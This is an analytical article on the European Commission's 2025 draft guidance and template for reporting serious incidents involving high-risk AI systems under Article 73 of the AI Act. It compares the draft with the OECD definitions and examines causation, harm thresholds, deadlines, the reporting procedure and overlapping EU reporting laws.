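# The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance and template for reporting serious AI incidents

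## The reporting duty and the OECD definitions before September 2025

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains in 67 paragraphs when and how companies must report serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems to public authorities. The Commission, the EU's executive, published it with a draft reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The reporting duty comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Commission's accompanying notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), gives the purposes of reporting as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

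### Systems and roles

Article 73 of the Act covers only "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that analyses medical scans and is itself a medical device can qualify in this way, although Article 73 limits what makers of medical devices must report. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that these uses include employment. Software that sorts job applications will therefore normally be high-risk too.

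An annotated edition of *Article 73* includes the Act's definitions of the parties. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer using the product to screen applicants is the deployer. The rejected applicant, who is the person harmed, has no role under Article 73.

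Reports go to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. This is the national body that enforces the Act for systems on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of Article 73, but it redirected reports on some systems to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which the draft guidance does not address.

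### The four harms and the deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its outcome. The incident or malfunction of the AI system must lead, "directly or indirectly", to a harm on this list:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management or operation, that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
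- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

Any one of these is enough to meet the definition, and only the reporting deadlines rank them. Every report is due "immediately", with an outer limit that depends on the event, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which reproduces the version of 27 July 2026.

| Event | Outer limit | Link to the AI system that makes a report due immediately |
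|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days | The provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Death of a person | 10 days | The provider or deployer has established a causal link, or suspects one |
| Widespread infringement, or harm (b) | 2 days | None stated |

The days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider that learns on 1 June that its hiring software has broken EU equality law must report it no later than 16 June. The deadline would be 11 June for a death and 3 June for an irreversible failure of a power grid. The Act does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts. If the days run from when an employer using the software discovers the incident, the provider may lose several of them before it hears anything.

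Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that is contrary to EU law protecting individuals' interests and meets one of two cross-border conditions. The first is harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place, or where the provider or deployer responsible is established. The second is harm to such interests by the same operator in at least three member states at the same time, through conduct with common features. Likely harm satisfies either condition, whereas Article 3(49) requires that the incident "leads to" harm. The two provisions are therefore hard to reconcile, and whether the two-day deadline applies depends on how one reads them.

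Article 73(5) allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report and a full one later, because two days is little time to find out why a complex system failed. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

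Article 73(7) also required the Commission to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft nearly eight weeks after that deadline. The duty was then due to apply from August 2026, so providers still had time, but they had good reason to want the guidance early because the Act leaves several key terms undefined.

The Act defines a serious incident as a kind of incident but never defines "incident", as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in the Californian and New York laws on advanced AI models. The word "serious" qualifies three of the four harms, but the Act gives no scale of injury, cost or duration for judging it. The Act also sets no limit on how "indirectly" an incident may lead to harm. For example, hiring software might wrongly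 rank an applicant last, so that the employer never opens her file, she stays unemployed for a year, and she becomes ill with depression as a result. Article 3(49) does not specify where in that chain the provider's responsibility to report ends.

### The OECD's vocabulary

The Commission could build on earlier work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. The OECD had set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, with a Commission official, Irina Orssich, among its co-chairs. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions that resulted. The OECD published them on 6 May 2024, a few days after the European Parliament announced a corrected text of the AI Act (Karathanasis, 2024, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*).

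The OECD definitions distinguish actual harm from potential harm. An "AI incident" is an event, circumstance or "series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from developing or using one or more AI systems or from their malfunction. A "serious AI incident" is a graver incident, and an "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An "AI hazard" is a case where harm could plausibly follow but has not, which includes near misses, and a "serious AI hazard" is a graver hazard.

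The European Commission writes that incident monitoring under the AI Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". In the OECD text, however, Perset and Aranda state that their definition of a serious incident follows the one then proposed for the Act, and they reprint the version that Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. This explains why the two lists of harms look so similar.

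| Harm | AI Act, Article 3(49) | OECD, serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or of groups |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of "management or operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption of "management and operation" |
| Rights | Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights |
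| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

The two definitions differ little on life and health, though the OECD paper expressly counts psychological harm and Article 3(49) does not mention it. The "and" in the OECD's infrastructure clause seems to be left over from the March 2024 text of the Act, which the final version changed to "or". Taken literally, the OECD wording would require a disruption of both management and operation, but it is hard to think of a case where this would change the result.

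The clause on rights matters far more. If hiring software rejects one woman because of her sex, and EU equality law forbids it, the rejection is a serious incident under the literal text of the Act, because point (c) sets no threshold for severity. Under the OECD definitions, the same rejection is an AI incident, but a serious one only if the violation is itself serious. The Act's text is therefore stricter, although the Commission reads a threshold into it in its draft guidance.

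Breaches of the labour and intellectual property rights that the OECD mentions may already fall under point (c), because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects fair working conditions and intellectual property. The gap between the EU's duty and the OECD's apparently wider definition is therefore smaller than it looks. It remains unclear which of the EU's many copyright and employment rules are "intended to protect" those Charter rights rather than to regulate a market.

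The Act has no counterpart to the OECD term "communities". Perset and Aranda use the term to cover, among other things, damage to democratic processes in countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure. A provider whose system did such damage in the EU would have to determine whether it also breached a fundamental-rights obligation or irreversibly disrupted infrastructure. The OECD paper also counts financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, whereas the Act does not specify what harm to property includes.

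Apart from the list of harms, the OECD definitions are broader than Article 73 in almost every respect. They apply to any AI system, high-risk or not. They include harm from development, such as training a model on proprietary material, which could infringe copyright, whereas Article 73 concerns systems already on the market. They also cover intentional misuse and harm that arises from interactions between several systems. The OECD uses the phrase "series of events" so that small incidents can together amount to a serious one, while the Act refers in the singular to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".

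The AI Act's reporting duty and the OECD definitions differ most clearly on potential harm. For example, a system that controls a waterworks might add far too much chlorine, and an engineer might notice before the water leaves the plant. Under the OECD definitions this is a hazard, probably a serious one. Under Article 3(49) it is not a serious incident, because nobody has suffered harm, so it need not be reported even if other waterworks could learn from it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues of the AI Act with California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. The comparison found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold.

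### The monitor and the common reporting framework

The draft names two OECD instruments built on these definitions. One is the AI Incidents Monitor, since renamed the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws its cases from news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards the AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. About 1,000 events enter this process each day, and the methodology gives the yield as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it accepts that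 the monitor probably captures only some of the incidents and hazards that occur.

Such a source is useful for tracking trends. Schwab and colleagues cite a sharp rise in the monitor's reports since January 2025. They also cite the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, which has 362 cases for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. They treat both as indicators of an upward trend, but not as a complete picture. A rise may partly reflect more press coverage.

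A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that never reach the news. Applicants rejected by hiring software rarely learn why, so journalists often have nothing to report and the monitor has nothing to find. The employer and the provider can see the pattern in their records, and Article 73 requires the provider to disclose a serious incident and then investigate it. The monitor can also pick up near misses, misuse and systems outside the high-risk category, and it does not depend on a company's willingness to report itself, but its entries do not oblige anyone to act.

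The other instrument is closer to what an authority needs. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible data fields from four existing schemes and reduced them to 29 criteria in eight groups. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's relation to the incident;
- information about the person submitting the report;
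- supporting material;
- the severity;
- the type of harm.

Anyone may submit a report, including a user or an injured person. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are all optional, because a bystander may not know them. But a market surveillance authority could hardly act without these details, and under Article 73(1) the country determines which authority should receive the report. Perset and colleagues anticipate this by presenting the framework as a complement to national rules and leaving others free to make more fields mandatory.

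### What alignment can mean

Authorities can therefore compare European reports with cases from elsewhere if the EU form uses the OECD's categories for harm, severity and causal role. Almost every serious incident under the Act is also an AI incident under the OECD's definition, though not always a serious one. However, many OECD incidents and all OECD hazards fall outside Article 3(49). European reports could be added to an international collection, but authorities cannot use the OECD's counts to check whether providers are meeting their duty under Article 73.

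Guidance cannot amend a regulation, so the Commission could not use it to make hazards reportable or to add harm to communities as a fifth ground for reporting. It could still use OECD ideas to interpret words already in the Act. The reporting framework lists ways in which a system may relate to an incident, and separates a "direct cause" from a "contributing factor" and a "failure to act". This helps somewhat with interpreting "indirectly", but it does not set a limit on how indirect the link can be. The OECD work offers very little help with "serious". Perset and Aranda call seriousness highly dependent on context and leave each jurisdiction to define it, so the Commission had to interpret the word itself.

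## How the draft defines a serious incident and its cause

### Incident and malfunction

The European Commission looked to other EU laws to define "incident". Paragraph 8 of the draft defines it as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", which resembles the definition in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Paragraph 10 defines a malfunction as any function not performing as intended, or a failure to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation.

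The definitions of "incident" and "malfunction" overlap almost entirely, and the distinction has no practical effect because Article 3(49) covers both. In paragraph 9, the Commission infers from the Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" that a malfunction is not an incident. It largely withdraws this inference in paragraph 11, where it asks readers not to treat the distinction as strict and explains that the Act mentions malfunctions for emphasis.

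The idea of a deviation causes more trouble, because a system can do exactly what its developer planned and still break the law. In paragraph 63, the Commission gives an example of a serious incident in which a tool infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises insurance premiums for people with certain hereditary conditions. That tool may well be working as designed, so its provider could argue that no incident has occurred. The OECD definition avoids this problem because it also covers harm from the ordinary use of a system.

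Paragraph 12 gives four examples of incidents or malfunctions: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. All of these are routine, and a single misclassification is enough to qualify. Requiring an incident or malfunction therefore excludes very little, and whether a provider must report depends mostly on causation and harm.

### The causation test

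Under paragraph 13, an incident causes harm if that harm "in its concrete form would not have occurred" without the incident. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The words "in its concrete form" matter when some harm would have happened anyway. Suppose software misses a tumour and the patient dies in March, but prompt treatment would have given her another year. The cancer would still have killed her, but not in March, so the error caused her death in its concrete form.

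The Commission adds a version for uncertain cases, in which the harm would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to occur. This phrase contains two standards. If experts think a correct scan would have had a 30% chance of saving a patient, one could call her survival reasonably likely, but not more probable than her death. The lower standard fits the Act better, since Article 73(2) requires a report once the provider has established a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

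Causation may also be indirect, which the Commission explains as "secondary effects". It gives four examples:

- A system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient.
- A system classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan for that reason.
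- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who pass.

In each example, a person makes a decision between the system's output and the harm, but the draft still treats the system as a cause of the harm. The medical examples illustrate only causation, because if the software is itself a medical device, Article 73 limits the provider's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights.

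The Commission does not limit the number of steps in the causal chain. In the example of the applicant who becomes depressed after a wrong ranking, the ranking caused her illness under paragraph 13 if she would otherwise have got the job and stayed well. The provider would rarely hear of such an illness, and could hardly ever show that a causal link was likely.

But-for tests also work badly where harm builds up from many small contributions. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied their own eight-part framework to ten incidents, including psychological harm from chatbots and large numbers of non-consensual deepfakes. In those two cases, they could not answer the but-for question for any individual interaction. The harm counted as serious under the framework only when they grouped the interactions by root cause.

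Recruitment raises a similar difficulty, because if fifty people apply for one post, hardly any of them can show that a fair system would have hired them. However, the relevant harm under Article 3(49)(c) is the breach of equality law, and unequal treatment can breach that law even if the applicant would not have been hired. The provider can test for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's apparent ethnicity.

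### Users who rely on a wrong output

Paragraph 14 counts an AI system as a cause of an incident only if the user follows the system's intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

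A doctor who trusts a wrong scan analysis is a user making an error. If paragraph 14 excluded that error, it would contradict the first example in paragraph 13. The two paragraphs are compatible only if the exclusion is limited to "unexpected" errors. Doctors consult such software in order to rely on it, so the provider should expect some of them to follow a wrong output. It should also expect some recruiters never to open the applications that the software has rejected.

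Suppose the provider's instructions require a second doctor to check every negative scan, and a busy hospital skips the check. The hospital is misusing the system, but in a foreseeable way. Whether the provider must report then depends on whether "wrong, unexpected use" means use that is both wrong and unexpected, or use that is either. The first reading is better. All foreseeable misuse is wrong by definition, so the second reading would exclude it, even though the Commission has just included it. A provider that wants to avoid reporting could still try to rely on the second reading.

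Paragraph 14 is also narrower than the medical-device definition that the Commission quotes in a footnote. That definition counts "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident. For example, a confusing screen might lead a recruiter to apply the criteria for one job to the applicants for another. If the provider had not expected this mistake, paragraph 14 would seem to exclude it, even though the provider is the one who can redesign the screen. The European Commission's questionnaire for respondents, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, has questions about the examples in paragraph 13 but none specifically about paragraph 14.

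### Health, infrastructure, property and the environment

The threshold for health is the most concrete. The European Commission adapted the list in paragraph 15 from EU guidance on medical devices. Serious harm can include:

- an illness or injury that threatens the person's life;
- impairment of part of the body or of how it works, even if only temporary;
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
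- medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment;
- a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that impairs significant life activities;
- foetal distress or death, and birth defects.

The list is broad and sets no minimum duration for a temporary impairment, so a broken wrist would probably qualify. Gomez and colleagues object that "serious harm to a person's health" presupposes a measurable threshold that developers do not have. Paragraph 15 partly supplies one, since a hospital admission is a definite event, but the provider will usually have to learn of it from the deployer.

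For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Paragraph 19 sets a low bar for "serious": a possible imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, or "disruption in social and economic activities", which would include a morning without trains. Irreversibility is much harder to satisfy. Paragraph 21 refers to damage that requires physical rebuilding, contamination of water, soil or air, essential records that nobody can reliably restore, and the loss of a satellite or a major node such as a power substation that would take years to replace. A three-day blackout therefore falls outside the definition if the grid restarts undamaged, however many homes lose power.

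Two days may not be enough for a provider to tell whether a disruption is irreversible. If the provider is unsure, the Commission asks it to submit an initial report (paragraph 22). This goes further than Article 73(5), which only allows an incomplete first report. The Commission also treats a severe operational disruption reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it (paragraphs 17 and 18). It does not extend this to incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption, which NIS2 also covers.

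The threshold for property contains the draft's only numerical test of harm. Under paragraph 27, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of repair or loss of value is not decisive, but should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Suppose the safety system of an industrial robot fails and the robot hits a machine that cost €40,000, which makes the minimum €2,000. A dent that costs €3,000 to repair would not be serious damage, because the machine still works. A broken part worth €1,500 would not qualify either, even if it stops the machine completely, because the damage is below the minimum.

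Paragraph 27 also mentions cultural or historical significance, people's livelihoods, permanence and knock-on effects, but does not explain how to weigh them. Purchase price is a poor measure of the value of an inherited painting or a house bought fifty years ago. The references to repair, replacement and usability suggest that the Commission had physical objects in mind, so a purely financial loss probably does not qualify.

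The environmental threshold is unfinished. Paragraphs 28 and 29 draw on EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime, and use the prior condition of the environment and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage as criteria. Paragraph 30 gives "contamination of environmental resources" and "disruption of natural ecosystems" as examples, followed by an ellipsis in square brackets where more should go. Read alone, the first example would cover a small spill that disperses within a day, though such a spill would hardly be serious under paragraph 29.

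### Fundamental rights and widespread infringement

The European Commission adds a condition, not found in the Act, for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. Paragraph 26 limits reporting to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. The Commission sets no numerical threshold for "large scale".

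Widespread infringement is a separate concept that determines whether the two-day deadline applies. In paragraph 32 the Commission requires a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well, so an infringement that is only likely to harm people in several countries does not trigger the deadline unless one of the four harms has occurred. Paragraph 4 is inconsistent with this because it describes the reporting duty as covering "serious incidents and widespread infringements".

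The Act better supports paragraph 32. In the European Commission's text of Article 73(3), the deadline applies to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 concerns only serious incidents, even though the phrase "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" affecting infrastructure looks like two independent triggers.

Under the draft, an "act or omission" can be anything causally related to the high-risk system (paragraph 33). A collective interest is one that a group shares (34), such as environmental protection, public health or the functioning of democratic institutions (35). Infringements occur concurrently if they happen at the same time (36).

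### A biased recruitment system and a refused loan

Two of the Commission's examples show how these tests combine. In one, recruitment software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. In the other, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable, and the bank refuses her a loan.

| Test | Biased recruitment system | One refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction (8–12) | Yes, as unexpected behaviour | Yes, as a misclassification |
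| Causation (13) | Yes, indirect | Yes, indirect |
| User's conduct (14) | No obstacle: the recruiter relies on the output | No obstacle: the bank relies on the score |
| Article 3(49)(c), read literally | Yes, a breach of equality law | Only if the refusal breaches a rights obligation |
| "Large scale" (26) | Yes, by the Commission's example | Apparently not |
| Report due | Within 15 days, or possibly 2 | None |

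The recruitment system is the easier case, but the scale of the harm depends on how one counts the rejections. An employer with twelve applicants may see three unfair rejections, while the provider, with two hundred such customers, may be responsible for hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or several when harm from one model is spread over many people or deployments. The example in paragraph 26 describes what the system does without mentioning any particular employer. This suggests that the provider should add up the rejections across its customers, although the Commission does not say so.

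If the provider is in Germany and employers in Spain, Italy and Poland use the software at the same time, the deadline could depend on which act counts as the infringement. If it is the German company's supply of a biased product, the harm reaches three other member states and the two-day limit could apply. If the infringing acts are the employers' separate rejections, each stays within one country and involves a different operator, so the limit would be 15 days. The broad reading of "act or omission" in paragraph 33 favours the shorter deadline.

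The refused loan doesn't injure anyone's health or damage any object, so only the rights category can apply. EU law contains no general right to a loan, but the refusal might still breach equality law if the system marked the applicant down for her ethnicity, or data protection law if her file included another person's debts. Either breach would satisfy Article 3(49)(c) as written, but a single refusal is not an infringement on a large scale.

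Paragraph 13 nevertheless presents the loan as an example of how an incident causes "the serious harms specified in Article 3(49)". A bank that read only that paragraph would conclude that it must report. The *Consultation Response* (2025) from AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, points to the same mismatch between large-scale infringements and single incidents. Most likely, the Commission meant the loan to illustrate the causal link and did not check it against paragraph 26. Its later credit example, in paragraph 62, describes "systemic loan rejections" of applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods, which fits the large-scale test.

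### Is the "large scale" test justified?

The Commission defends its test in paragraphs 24 and 25. It concedes that point (c) omits the word "serious", but argues that the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" needs to be read narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. It adds that without a filter, authorities could receive reports they do not need to act on or know about.

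The textual argument is weak. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" by listing what counts as one, so it is circular to infer an extra condition from the term itself. The phrase the Commission wants to interpret narrowly refers to a type of legal obligation. A narrow reading could exclude laws only loosely connected to the Charter, but it cannot determine how many people a breach must affect.

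The drafting history also counts against the Commission. Under Article 62 of the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the original proposal for the Act, providers had to report any serious incident "or any malfunctioning" that breached fundamental-rights obligations. A rights breach was therefore reportable without being a serious incident. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, moved "a breach of fundamental rights" into the definition of a serious incident. It put "serious" before the harms to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not before this one. The final Act keeps the same pattern, and so does its recital on incident reporting, as quoted by Springlex (2024). That lawmakers used "serious" for every other harm weakens the possible reply that they raised the threshold for rights breaches by moving them under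 the heading "serious incident".

The practical argument is much stronger. Read literally, point (c) would cover hiring software that mistakenly sends one applicant's CV to another, since data protection is a Charter right. Each report also creates work. Under Article 73, the market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If a credit-scoring system handled a million applications a year and one in a thousand ended in a breach, its provider alone might have to file a thousand reports a year.

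This argument supports some filter, but not necessarily one based on scale. The word "significantly" in paragraph 26 would already exclude the misdirected CV, and resembles the OECD's requirement of a serious violation. The scale condition excludes even grave harm to individuals. For example, if a biometric system misidentified one man and the police detained him for a week, the interference with his liberty would be significant but not large-scale. The condition also conflicts with the Commission's aim, in paragraph 2, of detecting harmful patterns "at an early stage", because a provider could wait until a pattern had become large before reporting it.

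A rule on counting could reduce the number of reports with less loss. Gomez and colleagues point out that DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to group related incidents that share a root cause. If the AI Act guidance did the same, a thousand unlawful refusals from one fault would require only one report, which the provider could file after the first significant breach and update as it found more. DORA also offers an example of a numerical threshold, since its criteria include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. The Commission seems not to have decided where to draw its own line, since it asks for examples on both sides in its questionnaire.

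Until a court decides the point, a provider that relies on paragraph 26 takes a risk, because guidance cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes.

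## Who reports, on what form, and how other reporting laws limit the duty

The provider must report serious incidents, but the deployer is often the first to notice that something has gone wrong. The procedure in paragraphs 37 to 55 of the draft therefore tends to start with the deployer.

### From the deployer to the Commission

A deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In paragraph 47, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duties. Under paragraph 48, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, with no exception for weekends. An employer that emails its software supplier on a Friday evening and gets no answer could therefore be responsible for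 the report by Saturday evening.

An employer that rents hiring software can hardly investigate or correct it without access to the model or its training data. The Commission does not explain how far the duties shrink when a deployer takes them over, or whether they return to the provider if the provider later responds. It would be sensible to expect the deployer only to file the report, stop using the system if necessary and keep its own records.

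If the provider does answer, it reports to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If it does not know the exact location, the deployer's place of business counts instead (paragraph 37). The provider must then cooperate with the authority, which includes "communicating and reacting" within 24 hours (paragraph 45). This can only realistically mean that a provider asked for training data must acknowledge the request within that time, not fulfil it.

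The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take measures, and it must notify the Commission even if it has not acted (53). Paragraph 54, on the Commission's own role, is unfinished and consists only of the note "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". Without such a system, the Polish authority might not learn of a fault that the Spanish authority has known about for weeks, even though paragraph 2 lists early warning as the first objective.

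Several other passages are placeholders. Paragraph 41 introduces an example about medical devices but does not give it, and the lists in paragraphs 43, 45 and 48 end in bracketed ellipses. Paragraph 46 should explain when a provider must communicate with notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products before sale, but stops after the word "if". In its questionnaire, the European Commission asks respondents to suggest the missing factors.

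### A worked example

Suppose a Spanish retail chain uses new hiring software from a German company. In June 2028, the chain's personnel manager compares results from sixty shops and finds that the software has rejected nearly every applicant with an Arabic name. This is a large-scale rights infringement, but it affects only one country, so the outer limit for reporting it is 15 days.

| Date | Event | Paragraphs |
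|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 June, 10:00 | The retailer identifies the incident | 47 |
| Tuesday 6 June, 9:00 | The retailer emails the provider, and then informs the Spanish authority | 47 |
| Wednesday 7 June, 8:00 | The provider answers, an hour before its duties would have passed to the retailer | 48 |
| Thursday 8 June | The provider tells the authority that it will switch off the ranking function, saves a copy of the system and its logs, and switches the function off | 42–43 |
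| Tuesday 13 June | Tests with paired applications confirm the bias, and the provider files an initial report | 38–39 |
| Tuesday 20 June | Last day for the authority to take measures | 51 |
| Friday 14 July | The provider files its final report | No deadline |

The provider reports on 13 June because the tests have established a causal link, which makes a report due immediately. The authority might object that the retailer's figures had already made a link reasonably likely a week earlier.

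If the tests had been inconclusive, the 15-day outer limit would have mattered. Its date is uncertain because the draft does not define when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident. Paragraph 38 counts from the provider's awareness, so the limit would be 21 June if the provider became aware when the retailer's email arrived. But paragraph 22 refers to the "provider/deployer", so the count could start from the retailer's discovery and end on 20 June. The reporting form also has an entry for the date the company became aware of "reportability". If the count started then, and the provider's lawyers took until 16 June to conclude that the incident was reportable, the limit would move to 1 July.

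The last interpretation would reward slow legal review. It would be better to start the reporting period when the provider receives information that points to a serious incident. This would not be too harsh, because the first report may be incomplete and the provider can later conclude that the incident was not reportable.

The final report has no deadline. By comparison, NIS2 requires one within a month of the full notification.

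### Preserving evidence

Under Article 73(6), the duty to inform the authorities before altering the system applies only to investigations. In paragraph 42, the European Commission extends this to "any change" that could impair the authority's assessment. A quick repair therefore counts even if the provider does not make it in order to investigate. Paragraph 43 gives examples:

- updating software, replacing hardware or changing the configuration of components directly involved in the incident;
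- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms.

This need not conflict with the duty to take corrective action, because the provider only has to inform the authority and does not need its permission. Biased software rejects more applicants every day it runs, but the German company could send a message and switch off the ranking function within the same hour.

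Systems that change automatically are harder to handle. Hiring software might retrain itself every night on recruiters' choices, or delete its logs after thirty days. The provider would have to stop these routines to preserve the evidence, but the draft gives no advice on them. It also does not specify whether a provider that keeps an exact copy of the old version may repair the system before informing the authority. A copy would make it possible to reconstruct what happened, which is one of the factors in paragraph 43. But updates to the faulty component are on the list regardless, so informing the authority first is safer.

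### The reporting form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is the draft template, and has five parts:

1. Administrative information, including the receiving authority, the dates, the type of report, the category of harm, contact details and any report already made under another law.
2. The AI system, including its registration number in the EU database, name, intended purpose and software version.
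3. The incident, with a description of what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, as well as the estimated number of users affected, remedial action and the person who first reported it.
4. The provider's analysis, with preliminary findings and planned investigations in early reports, and root causes in the final one. The provider must also indicate whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.
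5. General comments.

The form makes it easier to report early. A provider can mark its report as initial and give the expected date of the next one. It can later file a final report that classifies the incident as non-reportable and explains why. The form ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident, which may reassure companies that fear lawsuits.

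Several fields in the template, such as those for serial number, lot or batch number, and firmware version, suit physical products better than software. Another field is for the date the "Manufacturer", a term from product law, became aware of the incident. The Commission probably adapted a form for medical devices. The template has no field for the general-purpose model a system may be built on, although a fault in that model could affect many other products.

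The field for "users affected" is a more serious problem, because the users of hiring software are employers and the people harmed are applicants. The Spanish retailer could truthfully enter one user, and the authority would learn how many applicants the software had rejected only if someone included the number in the free-text description. That number matters because, under paragraph 26, a rights infringement is reportable only if it is on a large scale.

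The categories of harm don't quite match the Act either. They include "All other reportable incidents", although Article 3(49) has no such category. They also omit widespread infringement, so an authority could not tell from the tick-boxes that the two-day deadline applied.

The form also does little to align European reports with the OECD's framework. It has no separate fields for the title, severity or supporting material, which are three of the framework's seven mandatory criteria. Reporters would explain the system's causal role in the free-text description, whereas the OECD would let them choose from a list. Someone would have to read and code each European report before adding it to an international collection.

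### When another law requires a report

Many incidents also trigger a report under another EU law. Article 73(9) of the AI Act limits this duplication for the uses listed in Annex III. If the provider has an equivalent reporting duty, the only incidents it must report under the AI Act are infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) does the same for medical devices. The table shows how the European Commission applies these rules, and the rules for other products, in paragraphs 56 to 67 of the draft guidance.

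| Other law | What it requires companies to report | What remains under Article 73, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| CER, the directive on the resilience of critical services | Actual or potential significant disruption of an essential service, within 24 hours | Rights infringements |
| NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | Significant incidents, with a warning in 24 hours and a notification in 72 | Rights infringements (60), though paragraph 64 leaves the overlap for later |
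| DORA, the law on digital resilience in finance | Major IT incidents at financial firms | Rights infringements |
| Medical device regulations | Serious incidents with devices | Rights infringements |
| GDPR, the data protection law | Personal data breaches | Left for later |
| Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Left for later |
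| Laws on lifts, toys and other products in Annex I, Section A | Depends on the product | All serious incidents, possibly in addition to the other report |
| Laws on vehicles, aviation and other products in Annex I, Section B | Depends on the product | Nothing |

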